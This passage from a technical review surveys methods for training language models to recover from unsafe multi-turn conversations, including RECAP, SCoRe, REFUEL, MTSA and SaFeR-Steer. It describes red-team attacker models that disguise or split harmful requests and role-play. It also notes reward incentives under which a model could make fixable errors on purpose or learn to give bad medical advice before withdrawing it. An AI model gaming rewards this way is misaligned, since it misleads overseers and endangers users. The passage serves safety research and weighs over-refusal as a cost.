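| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Safe requests that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

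The second row is close to what the models practised. The third is more informative because both models still improved by about 15 points without any supplied reasoning. GPT-4o assigned these scores, but human raters who checked 250 replies found a similar difference, with 82.0% safe after ordinary training and 92.8% after RECAP. Mathematics scores stayed level or rose slightly.

Peng and colleagues also varied the source and length of the prefills, and the share of harmful prompts that had them. Every share they tried, from 25% to 100%, produced safer models than using no prefills. But models were less safe at 100% than at intermediate shares, apparently because they no longer practised starting their own reasoning safely. Longer prefills generally helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

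When they replaced the unsafe prefills with safe reasoning from another source, the model ended up clearly less safe than with no prefills. They argue that a model can earn its reward by following good reasoning it didn't produce, without learning to correct anything. Careful conversation histories from another model might have the same drawback in multi-turn safety training, but the experiment only tested reasoning within a single reply.

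### From flawed reasoning to whole turns

Recovery is easier in private reasoning than in a conversation. The model can correct itself before the user sees anything, and RECAP's reward depends only on the request and the final reply. In a conversation, a judge that saw only these would give full marks to "No. Keep taking it until you have spoken to your doctor or pharmacist", even after five turns of the opposite advice. Applying RECAP to whole turns would therefore require a judge that reads the conversation history.

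*PivotOPD* (2026) trains agents that carry out tasks to recover from mistakes at the level of whole turns. The agent first attempts the task, and a teacher model reviews the record and names a better action at selected turns. If the agent's action was different, the method treats that turn as a pivotal mistake. It then returns to the situation just after the mistake, gives the agent a hint about the best next action, and has it write a recovery turn. That turn becomes a training example with the hint removed, so the agent learns to recover without help. The method can repeat this for several turns, carrying out each recovery action in a replay of the environment.

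*MAIGO* applies a similar idea to questions that users reveal bit by bit. The model being trained generates its final answer with its own earlier replies in context. The target probabilities come from a slowly updated copy of the model, which gets the user's messages and a complete restatement of the task but none of the earlier replies. This trains the model to answer after a flawed history as it would after a clean one.

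Both methods start from the model's own mistakes, so they provide little evidence about scripted turns. *MAIGO*'s target is also limited for advice because the reference copy's input omits the earlier replies, so nothing prompts it to retract one.

### Can scripted mistakes prepare a model for its own?

Some of the results above suggest that scripted bad turns can teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. Qi and colleagues also sampled their model's replies under many different settings, which can lead a model to begin a harmful reply on its own instead of refusing. This produced harmful content for 54.9% of requests before recovery training and 11.3% after it. The test can't show whether the model recovered from its own bad openings or produced fewer of them, which is possible because half of the training examples were ordinary refusals.

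RECAP's gains on disguised requests have the same ambiguity, but Peng and colleagues also looked at the reasoning. On these requests, the model wrote all of its reasoning, and it reconsidered in 74.2% of cases after RECAP and 43.9% after ordinary training. When the researchers did supply flawed reasoning, 68.9% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own continuation. If the model had only learned to detect where the inserted text ended, most would have come immediately. The source of the flawed reasoning also made little difference, since another model trained on flawed reasoning from a Llama model did about as well as one trained on reasoning from the Qwen-based model.

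Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found much worse transfer. In their tests, a model answers a problem, is told there might be an error, and answers again. One method trained the model on stored pairs of a wrong answer from the original model and a correct answer to imitate. As training went on, the model got better at correcting stored answers, including answers to new problems, but worse at correcting the answers it was now producing itself.

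A second comparison, on programming, shows the same pattern. The first column gives the percentage of faulty programs from another model, PaLM 2, that each model repaired. The others give its success on its own first and second attempts:

| Training | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs | Own first attempt | Own second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Stored corrections | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
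| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

Training a model on stored corrections raised its success at repairing PaLM 2's programs by 12.5 points, but its second attempts at its own programs became worse than its first. The two tests used different sets of problems, so this comparison is less clean than the one on mathematics.

SCoRe, proposed by Kumar and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In the first stage, the model earns reward for its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. In the second stage, it earns reward for both attempts, with a bonus for improving on the first. Without such measures, even reinforcement learning on the model's own answers taught it to give its best answer first and then leave that answer unchanged.

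The stored mistakes in the mathematics experiment came from the same model before training. If even these were too different from its current mistakes, scripted ones could be worse. But the corrections in the stored pairs were also prewritten, whereas in RECAP the current model writes the recovery itself, and half of the prompts have no prefill. Kumar and colleagues report that starting some of SCoRe's training from the original model's first attempts helped, especially with limited data. A mistake the current model didn't make may therefore be a useful starting point, as long as the model has to find its own correction. The two papers don't establish this, because they differ in tasks, models and algorithms.

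Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, compared artificial mistakes with a model's own directly, though their study is about document search, not dialogue. Their model collects several documents to answer a question, adding each document it finds to its next query. A wrong document stays in the query, much as a bad turn stays in a history. Half of the training histories always contained only correct documents. The researchers varied the other half and measured how often the model found everything it needed within its first five results:

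| Other half of the training histories | Questions with all documents found |
|---|---|
| Only correct documents | 44.6% |
| Wrong documents inserted artificially | 47.9% |
| The model's own searches, collected once | 48.4% |
| The model's own searches, collected again at each pass through the data | 50.5% |

Artificial mistakes, matched in number to the model's own, gave slightly more than half of the total gain. The model's own mistakes were hardly better when the researchers collected them only once, with a difference of five questions on a 1,000-question test. The rest of the gain came from collecting new mistakes as the model changed. Drawing new artificial mistakes at each pass didn't help, so variety alone can't explain that part of the gain.

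Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained the last version five more times and got an average of 49.3%, so the benefit of fresh mistakes may be smaller than it appears in the table. They also tested recovery more directly by giving different versions of the model the same 3,403 partly finished searches. The versions did about equally well when the history contained no wrong documents. After one wrong document, the version trained only on correct histories found a missing document 25.0% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the version trained on its own searches collected once and 35.8% for the version trained on fresh ones.

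For safety training, this suggests starting with scripted mistakes, which take little work to produce, and adding mistakes the current model makes if the remaining failures justify the extra work. The analogy is weakest for the hardest part of the tablet conversation, which is acknowledging that an earlier turn was wrong. After retrieving a wrong document, the search model only has to find the next right one.

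### The tablet conversation as a recovery example

To turn the scripted tablet conversation into a training example, the builder keeps the system prompt, the six user messages and the five bad replies as context. The loss covers only the sixth reply and the token that ends it. A good target could be:

> No, please don't stop it. I told you to skip your tablet, and that was wrong. Your normal readings may mean that the tablet is working, and we can't tell from your friend's experience what would happen to you. Have you missed any doses? Don't take extra tablets to catch up. Call your pharmacist today. They can tell you how to restart if you've missed some, and what might help with the tiredness. If you have chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness, call an ambulance.

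The reply answers the question, then says plainly that the assistant gave the earlier advice and that it was wrong. It also corrects the reasons behind the advice, because a user who still believes that normal readings prove the tablet unnecessary may stop again next week. It asks about missed doses because the right next step depends on the answer, and it suggests a pharmacist because the user complained that the doctor is impossible to reach. One admission is enough, since a long apology would push the instructions further down.

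Whoever writes this target has to see the bad turns. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang and colleagues hide the student's error from the teacher, which can work for a mathematical derivation. But a pharmacist who read only the first, harmless part of the tablet conversation would write sound advice without knowing that there was anything to withdraw.

The same user messages can be used in two more examples. In the flattering history, the assistant never told the user to stop, so the target reply should admit a smaller mistake, such as "I made it sound as though stopping would be fine, and I shouldn't have." In the careful history, the target reply should stand by the earlier advice. Because the user's messages are identical, the model has to use the assistant's earlier turns to produce the right reply.

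A builder could also follow RECAP and let the current model write the sixth reply. The judge would then need separate criteria for answering safely, withdrawing the advice, correcting the reasons and asking about doses. With a single criterion for safety, a curt refusal would score as high as a full correction.

### Unwanted lessons

If every scripted bad turn is too permissive and every recovery is a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever a history looks odd. To counter this, RECAP also trains on overcautious prefills, from which the model recovers by helping. When Peng and colleagues put prefills only on harmful prompts, helpfulness on harmless ones fell as the share of prefills rose. The full method, with both kinds of prefill, raised the 8B model's score on safe requests from 78.0% to 91.9%. Qi and colleagues' win rate on ordinary instructions is a weaker check for excessive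 refusal, since they seldom sound dangerous.

Kumar and colleagues measured the opposite risk to missed corrections, that a model takes back right answers, on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of all problems on which the second attempt changed the result:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections only | 5.4 | 19.6 |
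| Successful corrections and right answers kept | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Stored pairs of wrong and right answers | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Stored pairs and right answers kept | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on successful corrections made nearly four right answers wrong for every wrong answer it fixed. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right mostly solved that problem, but the model also fixed fewer wrong answers. With the stored pairs, the same addition overcorrected, and the model's second attempts never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. A developer who adds conversations like the careful tablet history to a safety set therefore has to measure both kinds of change to find how many to add.

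Rewarding recovery can create an incentive to make mistakes. SCoRe adds a bonus of $b(r_2 - r_1)$ to the reward for the second attempt, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $b = 2$, a model that is right twice earns a total of 2, while one that is wrong and then right earns 3. If training credits the first attempt with the whole total, the model does best by making an error that it can fix. Kumar and colleagues' mathematics results show no sign of this, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Scripted turns avoid the incentive because the model doesn't choose them and gets no credit for them.

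That protection depends on the loss mask. If the loss covers every assistant turn, the model could learn to give the bad advice first and withdraw it afterwards. In examples like those of Qi and colleagues, the harmful opening and the refusal are in the same message, so the loss has to start at the first token of the refusal rather than at the beginning of the last assistant message.

To detect this error, the developer can compare the probability of the scripted replies before and after training, and check how the trained model answers the user's first message. If it now immediately agrees that the user can stop the tablet, the bad turns have probably become training targets. A test that supplies the bad turns and scores only the sixth reply can't reveal the error, because the model may still recover well.

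## Training on conversations the model generates itself

A scripted bad turn gives a model practice with a failure the developer anticipated. The model's own failures may be different, and they change during training. To train a model on histories it generates, the developer has to let it hold whole conversations and then reward or penalise what it did in them.

### One round of training

With the tablet conversation, one round could go like this:

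1. The developer samples a scenario, here the user who wants approval for stopping the tablet.
2. A user simulator writes the first message. The current model replies, the simulator answers that reply, and they alternate for six turns.
3. A judge model scores each reply, or reads the whole conversation and gives it one score.
4. The training algorithm decides how much of the score each reply deserves, which researchers call credit assignment. If the sixth reply went wrong because the fifth was "You know yourself better than anyone, and I trust your judgement," the fifth should take some of the blame.
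5. An update makes the replies that earned credit more likely and the others less likely.
6. The developer discards the conversations and generates new ones with the updated model.

Many methods skip most of the second step and have the current model write only the last reply to a stored conversation. The probability of such a six-turn training example is

$$p(u_1)\left[\prod_{i=1}^{5}\pi_{\text{data}}(a_i \mid h_i)\,P(u_{i+1}\mid h_i,a_i)\right]\pi_\theta(a_6\mid h_6)$$

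where $P$ describes the user. Training changes $\theta$, which appears only in the last factor. However long training continues, the first five replies still come from $\pi_{\text{data}}$. Zhu and colleagues, who train this way on MINT-Safe, report that attacks on their models succeeded over 10% less often, so the approach can work. But if the model's own second reply tends to be too encouraging, the stored history hides that, because another model's second reply is already in place.

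### Why old rollouts go stale

Skipping the last step causes a similar problem more slowly. Suppose the first batch of rollouts contains many flattering conversations and training makes the model less flattering. The updated model rarely produces those histories. It may lecture the user instead, and the user may get annoyed and hide missed doses. The old batch has no conversations like this. Its rollouts were on-policy when the model generated them, but they have become another fixed dataset.

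A developer can partly correct for this by reweighting the old conversations. To make them count as often as the new model would produce them, each history gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid h_i)}$$

The user's probabilities cancel out of the weight because the simulator hasn't changed. The weight is 1/32 if the new model is half as likely as the old one to give each of the five replies, and 32 if it is twice as likely, so a few conversations can dominate the batch. Reweighting also can't add histories that the old model never produced.

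Rollouts become more stale the more the model is trained between rounds of generation. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues generated about 64,000 conversations and trained on them in batches of 128, which takes about 500 updates per pass. By the last of these updates, the model differed somewhat from the one that wrote the conversations. In another experiment, they generated only 32 conversations at a time.

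### Two endings for the same conversation

REFUEL, which Gao and colleagues tested in these experiments, handles credit assignment by generating two continuations of the same conversation. The current model $\pi_k$ first holds a conversation with a simulated user. The algorithm then picks a turn at random, returns to the history $h$ at that turn, and has the model write a different reply. The model and the simulator continue both versions to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation, giving $R$ to the version with reply $a$ and $R'$ to the one with $a'$.

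Everything before the chosen turn is identical, so the difference between the scores reflects the two replies and what followed them. What followed depends partly on chance: a careful third reply may happen to lead to a poor sixth one, which makes the third look worse than it was. These chance effects average out over many pairs, and $R - R'$ is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other.

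To turn this into training, let $Q(h,a)$ be the expected final score if the model gives reply $a$ after history $h$ and carries on as it does now. Each update should raise $Q$ without moving the model too far from $\pi_k$. With $\eta$ controlling how far it may move, the ideal new policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid h) = \frac{\pi_k(a\mid h)\,e^{\eta Q(h,a)}}{Z(h)}$$

Here $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It would require a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. Taking logarithms gives

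$$Q(h,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid h)}{\pi_k(a\mid h)} + \ln Z(h)\right]$$

Both replies follow the same history, so subtracting the equation for $a'$ from the one for $a$ removes $Z(h)$. Gao and colleagues then put the observed scores in place of the unknown $Q$ values and train the model to reduce the squared error:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_k(a\mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a'\mid h)}{\pi_k(a'\mid h)}\right] - (R-R')\right)^2$$

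Suppose the algorithm goes back to the user's third message about the tablet, the one about the friend, and generates two replies. One warns that the friend's case may be different, and the conversation that follows scores 0.8. The other calls the friend's experience encouraging, and that conversation scores 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, fitting this pair exactly would multiply the odds of the warning over the encouragement by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. This assigns credit to the third reply even though the unsafe advice came later, which training on the last reply alone can't do.

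### What REFUEL's comparisons isolate

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user, on conversations of up to five turns that began with reasoning tasks. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those of the original 8B model in 500 test conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model, so 50% means no improvement. All the rows use the same kind of regression loss, but they differ in where the conversation history came from and in whether training covers only the last turn or any turn.

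| History in training | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Model's own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Stored | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Model's own (REFUEL, first iteration) | Any | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
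| Model's own (REFUEL, second iteration) | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Using the model's own histories added between two and three points on average, as did training on any turn instead of the last. By the fifth turn, the gain from using its own histories was 9.4 points with last-turn training and 4.8 with any-turn training. REFUEL's 8B model also did better than Llama-3.1-70B on turns four and five, though the larger model was well ahead on the first two turns and had a higher average, 61.2%.

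The rows differ in more than who wrote the earlier assistant turns, because the models trained on stored histories did about four or five points better on the first turn, where there are no earlier assistant turns. The likely reason is the mix of conversation lengths. About 54% of the stored conversations had a single turn and only 3% had five, whereas each length made up about 20% of the model's own conversations. Models trained on their own histories therefore saw about six times as many five-turn conversations, which could explain part of the gain on turn five. The test also used the same simulated user as the rollouts.

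A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The user's questions came from existing datasets, in a fixed order, whatever the assistant answered. With last-turn training, the two versions then differed mainly in whether the stored assistant or the current model had answered the earlier questions. This is the closest that any of these studies comes to changing only the author of the history:

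| Dataset and algorithm | Stored answers in the history | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH, RLOO | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Anthropic's HH, REBEL | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| UltraInteract, RLOO | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| UltraInteract, REBEL | 70.4 | 73.4 |

(RLOO and REBEL are two reinforcement learning algorithms. REFUEL extends REBEL to many turns.)

Training on histories the model generated itself raised the win rate in all four comparisons, but by no more than three points. With 500 test conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so none of the differences is convincing by itself. The effect on long conversations could be larger than these averages, because 31% of the HH dialogues and 59% of the UltraInteract ones have only one turn and so no earlier answers to replace.

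REFUEL scored 82.8% on HH and 79.6% on UltraInteract. Training on any turn with stored histories scored 78.6% on HH and 34.4% on UltraInteract. The UltraInteract score is far below 50%, so training made the model worse, and the RLOO version did just as badly. Such a large failure probably has some cause besides who wrote the history, so the 45-point difference from REFUEL is weak evidence for on-policy training.

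In the second iteration, generating new conversations with the updated model raised the average from 56.3% to 56.6%, a difference well within chance. Stale rollouts may therefore not matter much after a single pass on tasks like these. None of this was safety training, though. The reasoning tasks don't involve a user who pushes for a harmful answer, and on HH, GPT-4 compared dialogues on helpfulness.

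### Training an attacker alongside the model

Guo and colleagues apply REFUEL's loss to safety. Their framework, MTSA, replaces the ordinary simulated user with a red-team model that tries to get a harmful answer from the target model. They built the attacker by fine-tuning Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open chat model, on 100 examples they selected for diversity from a set of 400. Before each message, the attacker writes out its reasoning about the target's responses so far. It can reverse the apparent purpose of a question, split it into harmless-looking parts, play a role, or mix these approaches.

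Each of the three rounds uses 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. The attacker and the target converse for up to five turns. The researchers then create alternative replies, continue the conversations from them, and use the final scores to train the target with REFUEL's loss. A reward model called ArmoRM balances safety against helpfulness. The researchers also train the attacker, rewarding it for eliciting unsafe replies and for varying its attacks. The updated models then converse in the next round.

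The target is still fairly unsafe in the first round, so resampling may not produce a safe alternative. Guo and colleagues therefore use a safety prompt to rewrite its harmful replies and continue from the rewritten versions, which the target might not have written without the prompt. Later rounds use the target's own samples.

They trained two target models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and another copy of Zephyr-7B-beta. The table gives Zephyr's results as percentages, where lower is safer. MART and HARM are earlier automated red-teaming methods. CoSafe contains multi-turn questions whose meaning depends on earlier turns, and BeaverTails contains single questions.

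| Training | Attacks by MTSA's final attacker | CoSafe | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 41.2 | 24.5 |
| HARM, three rounds | 52.5 | 26.8 | 17.5 |
| MART, three rounds | 48.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| MTSA, one round | 42.5 | 27.6 | 16.5 |
| MTSA, two rounds | 30.5 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| MTSA, three rounds | 23.5 | 18.8 | 11.5 |

The final attacker's success rate against Llama fell similarly, from 50.5% to 24.0%. The comparison with MART and HARM in the first column is biased towards MTSA, because MTSA's target models trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. Results on unfamiliar attacks are more informative. Against Zephyr, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%.

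The judge, GPT-4o, scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. As with XGuard-Train, a reply scored 4 can contain prohibited content, so the targets may have produced more harmful content than the success rates suggest. Zephyr's general conversation score hardly changed, going from 6.76 to 6.78 after training. The evidence on needless refusals is inconsistent. In the main results, Zephyr's score on XSTest, where lower is better, fell from 0.283 to 0.231, but the discussion of false refusals reports an increase of 5.62%.

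MTSA's experiments can't establish how much of the improvement comes from on-policy histories. Guo and colleagues found that their algorithm gave better safety and helpfulness than supervised fine-tuning and two preference-training methods, DPO and IPO, but that comparison changes the learning rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the histories. The gains from round to round don't isolate it either, because each round also brings more training and a stronger attacker. The attacker's success rate against the untrained Zephyr rose from 67.0% in its first version to 74.5% in its third. A target that trained on stored conversations with an equally strong attacker might have gained nearly as much.

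### From stored conversations to live attacks

Hu and colleagues combine stored conversations with rollouts in SaFeR-Steer. They start from single questions about images and expand each into a series of user messages. Some series are harmless, some disguise a risky aim, and some are strong attacks that already succeeded against a fixed target model. The researchers pair these messages with replies from Gemini-3-Pro to form the STEER-SFT conversations, then fine-tune the model on them.

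The next stage is reinforcement learning on 2,000 further scenarios. For each one, the current model holds five conversations with a "Safety Tutor", a prompted model that acts as both judge and attacker. The tutor scores every reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then adapts the next user message to that reply. If the model had told the tablet user "the decision is yours," the tutor could respond as the user, "Good, so you agree it's fine to stop."

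The tutor's scores for a reply become one number $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and the conversation's reward combines the worst reply with the average:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar r$$

Suppose five replies about the tablet score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, while in another conversation all six score 0.7. The averages are 0.77 and 0.70, so training on the average would favour the conversation with the terrible reply. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rewards are 0.43 and 0.70, so training would favour the consistently decent conversation.

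Each conversation's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group of five, and every reply in it gets that same advantage. This assigns credit more crudely than REFUEL does. In a group of just these two conversations, the average reward would be 0.57, and all six replies in the first conversation would get an advantage of −0.13. Training would discourage its five good replies as much as the bad one. Other conversations in which similar replies get a positive advantage have to offset this.

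### Is there a gap between static and dynamic safety?

Hu and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour learned from single questions doesn't transfer reliably to long conversations. They tested Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-5-nano to score each reply. A 7B model trained with TIS, a method based on single questions, passed the safety test on 82.5% of single questions but only 36.7% of conversations. For a model trained on SPA-VL, a single-turn dataset, the pass rate dropped from 77.1% to 37.3%.

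However, the two tests have different pass marks. A single reply must get the top safety score of 3, while a conversation must average at least 2.8, so a six-turn conversation can pass with one score of 2 if the rest are 3. Suppose a model scores 3 on 82.5% of replies, regardless of the conversation history. It will pass 72% of six-turn conversations if its other replies all score 2, and 32% if they all score 1 or less. The observed 36.7% lies between these, and the results of the other TIS and SPA-VL models also fall within their calculated ranges. The fall could therefore come largely from having more replies that can lose points. To show that the history itself makes replies less safe, an experiment would have to compare replies to the same request with and without it.

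The scoring guide also covers tone. A correct refusal that lectures the user scores 2, and a bare refusal scores 0. The pass rates therefore reflect a stricter standard than avoiding harmful help.

The turn-by-turn results are easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues borrow a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which allows for conversations of different lengths. If $n_i$ conversations are still free of failures before turn $i$ and $d_i$ of them fail at that turn, the estimated chance of getting past turn $t$ without a failure is

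$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Measure | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any unsafe reply | 82.1% | 32.2% | 67.9% | 28.2% |
| Conversations with a failure on the last turn | 55.7% | 2.6% | 44.3% | 3.4% |
| Estimated chance of no failure through turn 8 | 6.0% | 67.7% | 12.9% | 71.2% |

For the 3B model, the last row is equivalent to a constant failure rate of about 30% per turn before training and 5% after. The difference remains under stricter or looser definitions of failure. When only replies with negative safety scores, which indicate risky content, counted as failures, the base model had a 9% chance of getting through ten turns, compared with 80% for the trained model.

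The first two rows also offer weak evidence that the trained 3B model can recover after an unsafe reply. If both rows use the same definition of an unsafe reply, more than nine in ten of its conversations containing one still ended with an acceptable reply, compared with about a third before training. The model generated these unsafe replies itself, so scripted tests can't provide this evidence. But the attacks often end with their most openly harmful request, which may be the easiest to refuse, and a model can refuse it without taking back what it said earlier.

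On SafeMT, a benchmark from other researchers, attacks on the trained 3B model succeeded 6.2% of the time in two-turn conversations and 20.8% in eight-turn ones, compared with 25.6% and 33.5% for the original model. Training cut the rate by three quarters at two turns but by less than two fifths at eight turns, the longest conversations.

### How much the rollouts added

The ablations, in which Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method, help to divide up the gain. The table gives the 3B model's average pass rates over five sets of conversations:

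| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 27.1 |
| Fine-tuning on single turns | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on single turns | 17.1 | 32.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the earlier fine-tuning | 24.5 | 42.4 |
| Fine-tuning on stored conversations | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Both stages, without adaptive attacks | 51.1 | 64.0 |
| Both stages, without the combined reward | 51.1 | 65.9 |
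| Both stages, complete | 55.5 | 70.2 |

Much of the improvement came from training on fixed histories. Fine-tuning on Gemini's conversations raised the safety rate by 29 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone raised it by 12. A weak model may give five bad answers to the same scenario, which leaves little difference in quality for reinforcement learning to use. Fine-tuning first helps the model produce some good answers that reinforcement learning can build on.

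Reinforcement learning added 14 points to the fine-tuned model's score. About 4.5 of these disappeared when the tutor did not adapt its messages. This fixed the user's side of the conversation, but the model presumably still wrote its own replies during training. The remaining 9.5 points therefore combine the effects of the model's own histories, 2,000 more scenarios, and a reward for each conversation. Removing the combined reward also lowered the score by 4.5 points, so the scoring mattered about as much as the adaptive attacks.

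No row in the table changes only who wrote the earlier assistant turns, and comparing methods doesn't isolate the effect of that change either. SaFeR-VLM, which Hu and colleagues class as a static method, gave the 7B model a safety rate of 55.2% on conversations, while fine-tuning on their stored multi-turn data gave 50.3%. Multi-turn data alone evidently doesn't guarantee better multi-turn safety.

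A paired experiment could isolate the effect of which model generated the conversation history. Two copies of a model would first receive different safety training so that they make different mistakes. The first copy would hold conversations with an attacker and train on its own replies. The second would receive the same histories, write its own next replies, and train on those with the same judge and number of updates. A second pair would reverse the roles. If on-policy histories matter, each copy should end up safer in its own conversations when it trains on histories it generated. If they don't, developers could share one model's rollouts among many models and save most of the expense.

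### The cost of rollouts

The amount of computation needed varies with the method. In REFUEL's first experiment, with conversation lengths and turns chosen at random, each training pair needed an average of five replies from the 8B model and three user messages from the 70B simulator. Regenerating only the last turn needs two replies and no simulator. Each of REFUEL's two iterations took two hours on eight H100 processors. The experiments with fixed questions, which generated new conversations far more often, took two days on HH and four days on UltraInteract with the same hardware.

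Guo and colleagues estimate that training on the last turn uses 1,792 tokens and MTSA uses 2,158, of which 982 are newly generated. MTSA therefore uses about 20% more tokens, though they report the increase as 16.96% because they divide it by MTSA's total. SaFeR-Steer's reinforcement learning covers 2,000 scenarios five times each, with an average of 7.3 turns, so the model writes about 73,000 replies and the tutor has to judge them all.

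Rollouts also seldom reach rare failures, but an attacker can make those failures more common. If dangerous advice appears in 1% of conversations, only about 5% of groups of five rollouts contain both a failure and a success for the algorithm to compare. If an attacker raises the rate to 20%, about two thirds of the groups do. Much of the benefit of adversarial rollouts may come from raising the failure rate, which a good attacker could also do with stored histories.

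An attacker also misses some kinds of conversation. The harmfulness of the replies that MTSA's attacker elicited peaked at the third turn, with an average score of 3.49 out of 5, and fell to 2.15 by the eighth. Guo and colleagues explain that the attacker plans to succeed in the first few turns. Training against it would give little practice with a user like the one with the tablet, who asks the real question only after five messages.

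REFUEL's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues prove that, after $K$ iterations, at least one of the policies comes close to any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the training conversations cover:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k) \le O\left(H\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}} + H\sqrt{C_s C_y\,\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of turns and $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression. $C_s$ is a coverage ratio like the one for fixed datasets, but it compares how often $\pi^*$ and the current model reach a history. $C_y$ is the same ratio for replies. If $\pi^*$ reaches some history a hundred times as often as the current model does, the error term grows tenfold. Gao and colleagues note that methods of this kind don't explore strategically. A history that comes up once in 10,000 conversations adds almost nothing to $\epsilon$, so a model can satisfy the bound and still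 handle that history badly. This is a reason to keep some scripted bad turns alongside the rollouts.

The reward can also be wrong, and its errors do more damage in long conversations. When the reward depends on the worst reply, one misjudged turn can change the score of the whole conversation. If the tutor wrongly marks 2% of good replies as bad, it will mark down at least one reply in 18% of flawless ten-turn conversations, and training will then discourage all ten replies. With REFUEL, an error affects fewer replies, because each pair trains only the two replies at which the conversations diverge. But if the reward model scores the worse ending higher, training still favours the wrong reply. In the UltraInteract experiment with fixed questions, training on the last turn of stored histories earned the highest reward-model score, 0.93 against REFUEL's 0.87, but GPT-4 preferred REFUEL's model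 more often, by 79.6% to 70.4%.

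## Simulated users and partly on-policy methods

When a model trains on its own rollouts, the current model writes the assistant's turns, but a simulator usually writes the user's. Suppose the simulated tablet user responds to the first warning with "Good point, I'll call my doctor" and ends the conversation. A real user might have kept pushing, but the model gets no practice at the fifth and sixth replies. In stored conversations with real people, the user's messages are genuine but respond to a different assistant.

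### A bound on simulator error

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues prove a second theorem, which limits how much an unrealistic simulator can distort a policy's measured performance. It compares a single policy's expected return with real users, $J_{\text{real}}$, and with simulated ones, $J_{\text{sim}}$. After history $h$ and reply $a$, real users send their next message according to the distribution $\mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid h,a)$, and the simulator follows $\mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid h,a)$. The simulator error at turn $t$ is

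$$\delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim \text{real}}\left\|\mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid h,a) - \mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid h,a)\right\|_1$$

where the expectation covers the histories and replies that occur with real users.

The proof resembles the one for stored histories. In that proof the users stayed the same and the replies differed, whereas here the policy stays the same and the users differ. Let $D_t^{\text{user}}$ be the distance between the real and simulated distributions of histories at turn $t$. The existing mismatch can't grow by itself, and each new user message adds at most $\delta_t$, so $D_{t+1}^{\text{user}} \le D_t^{\text{user}} + \delta_t$. Summing over the conversation gives

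$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

This has the same quadratic form as the bound for stored histories. If the simulator shares 95% of its probability with real users at every turn, $\delta_i$ is 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for the six-turn tablet conversation is then 2.1, compared with a maximum return of 6. At 19 turns, the bound equals the maximum return and is uninformative.

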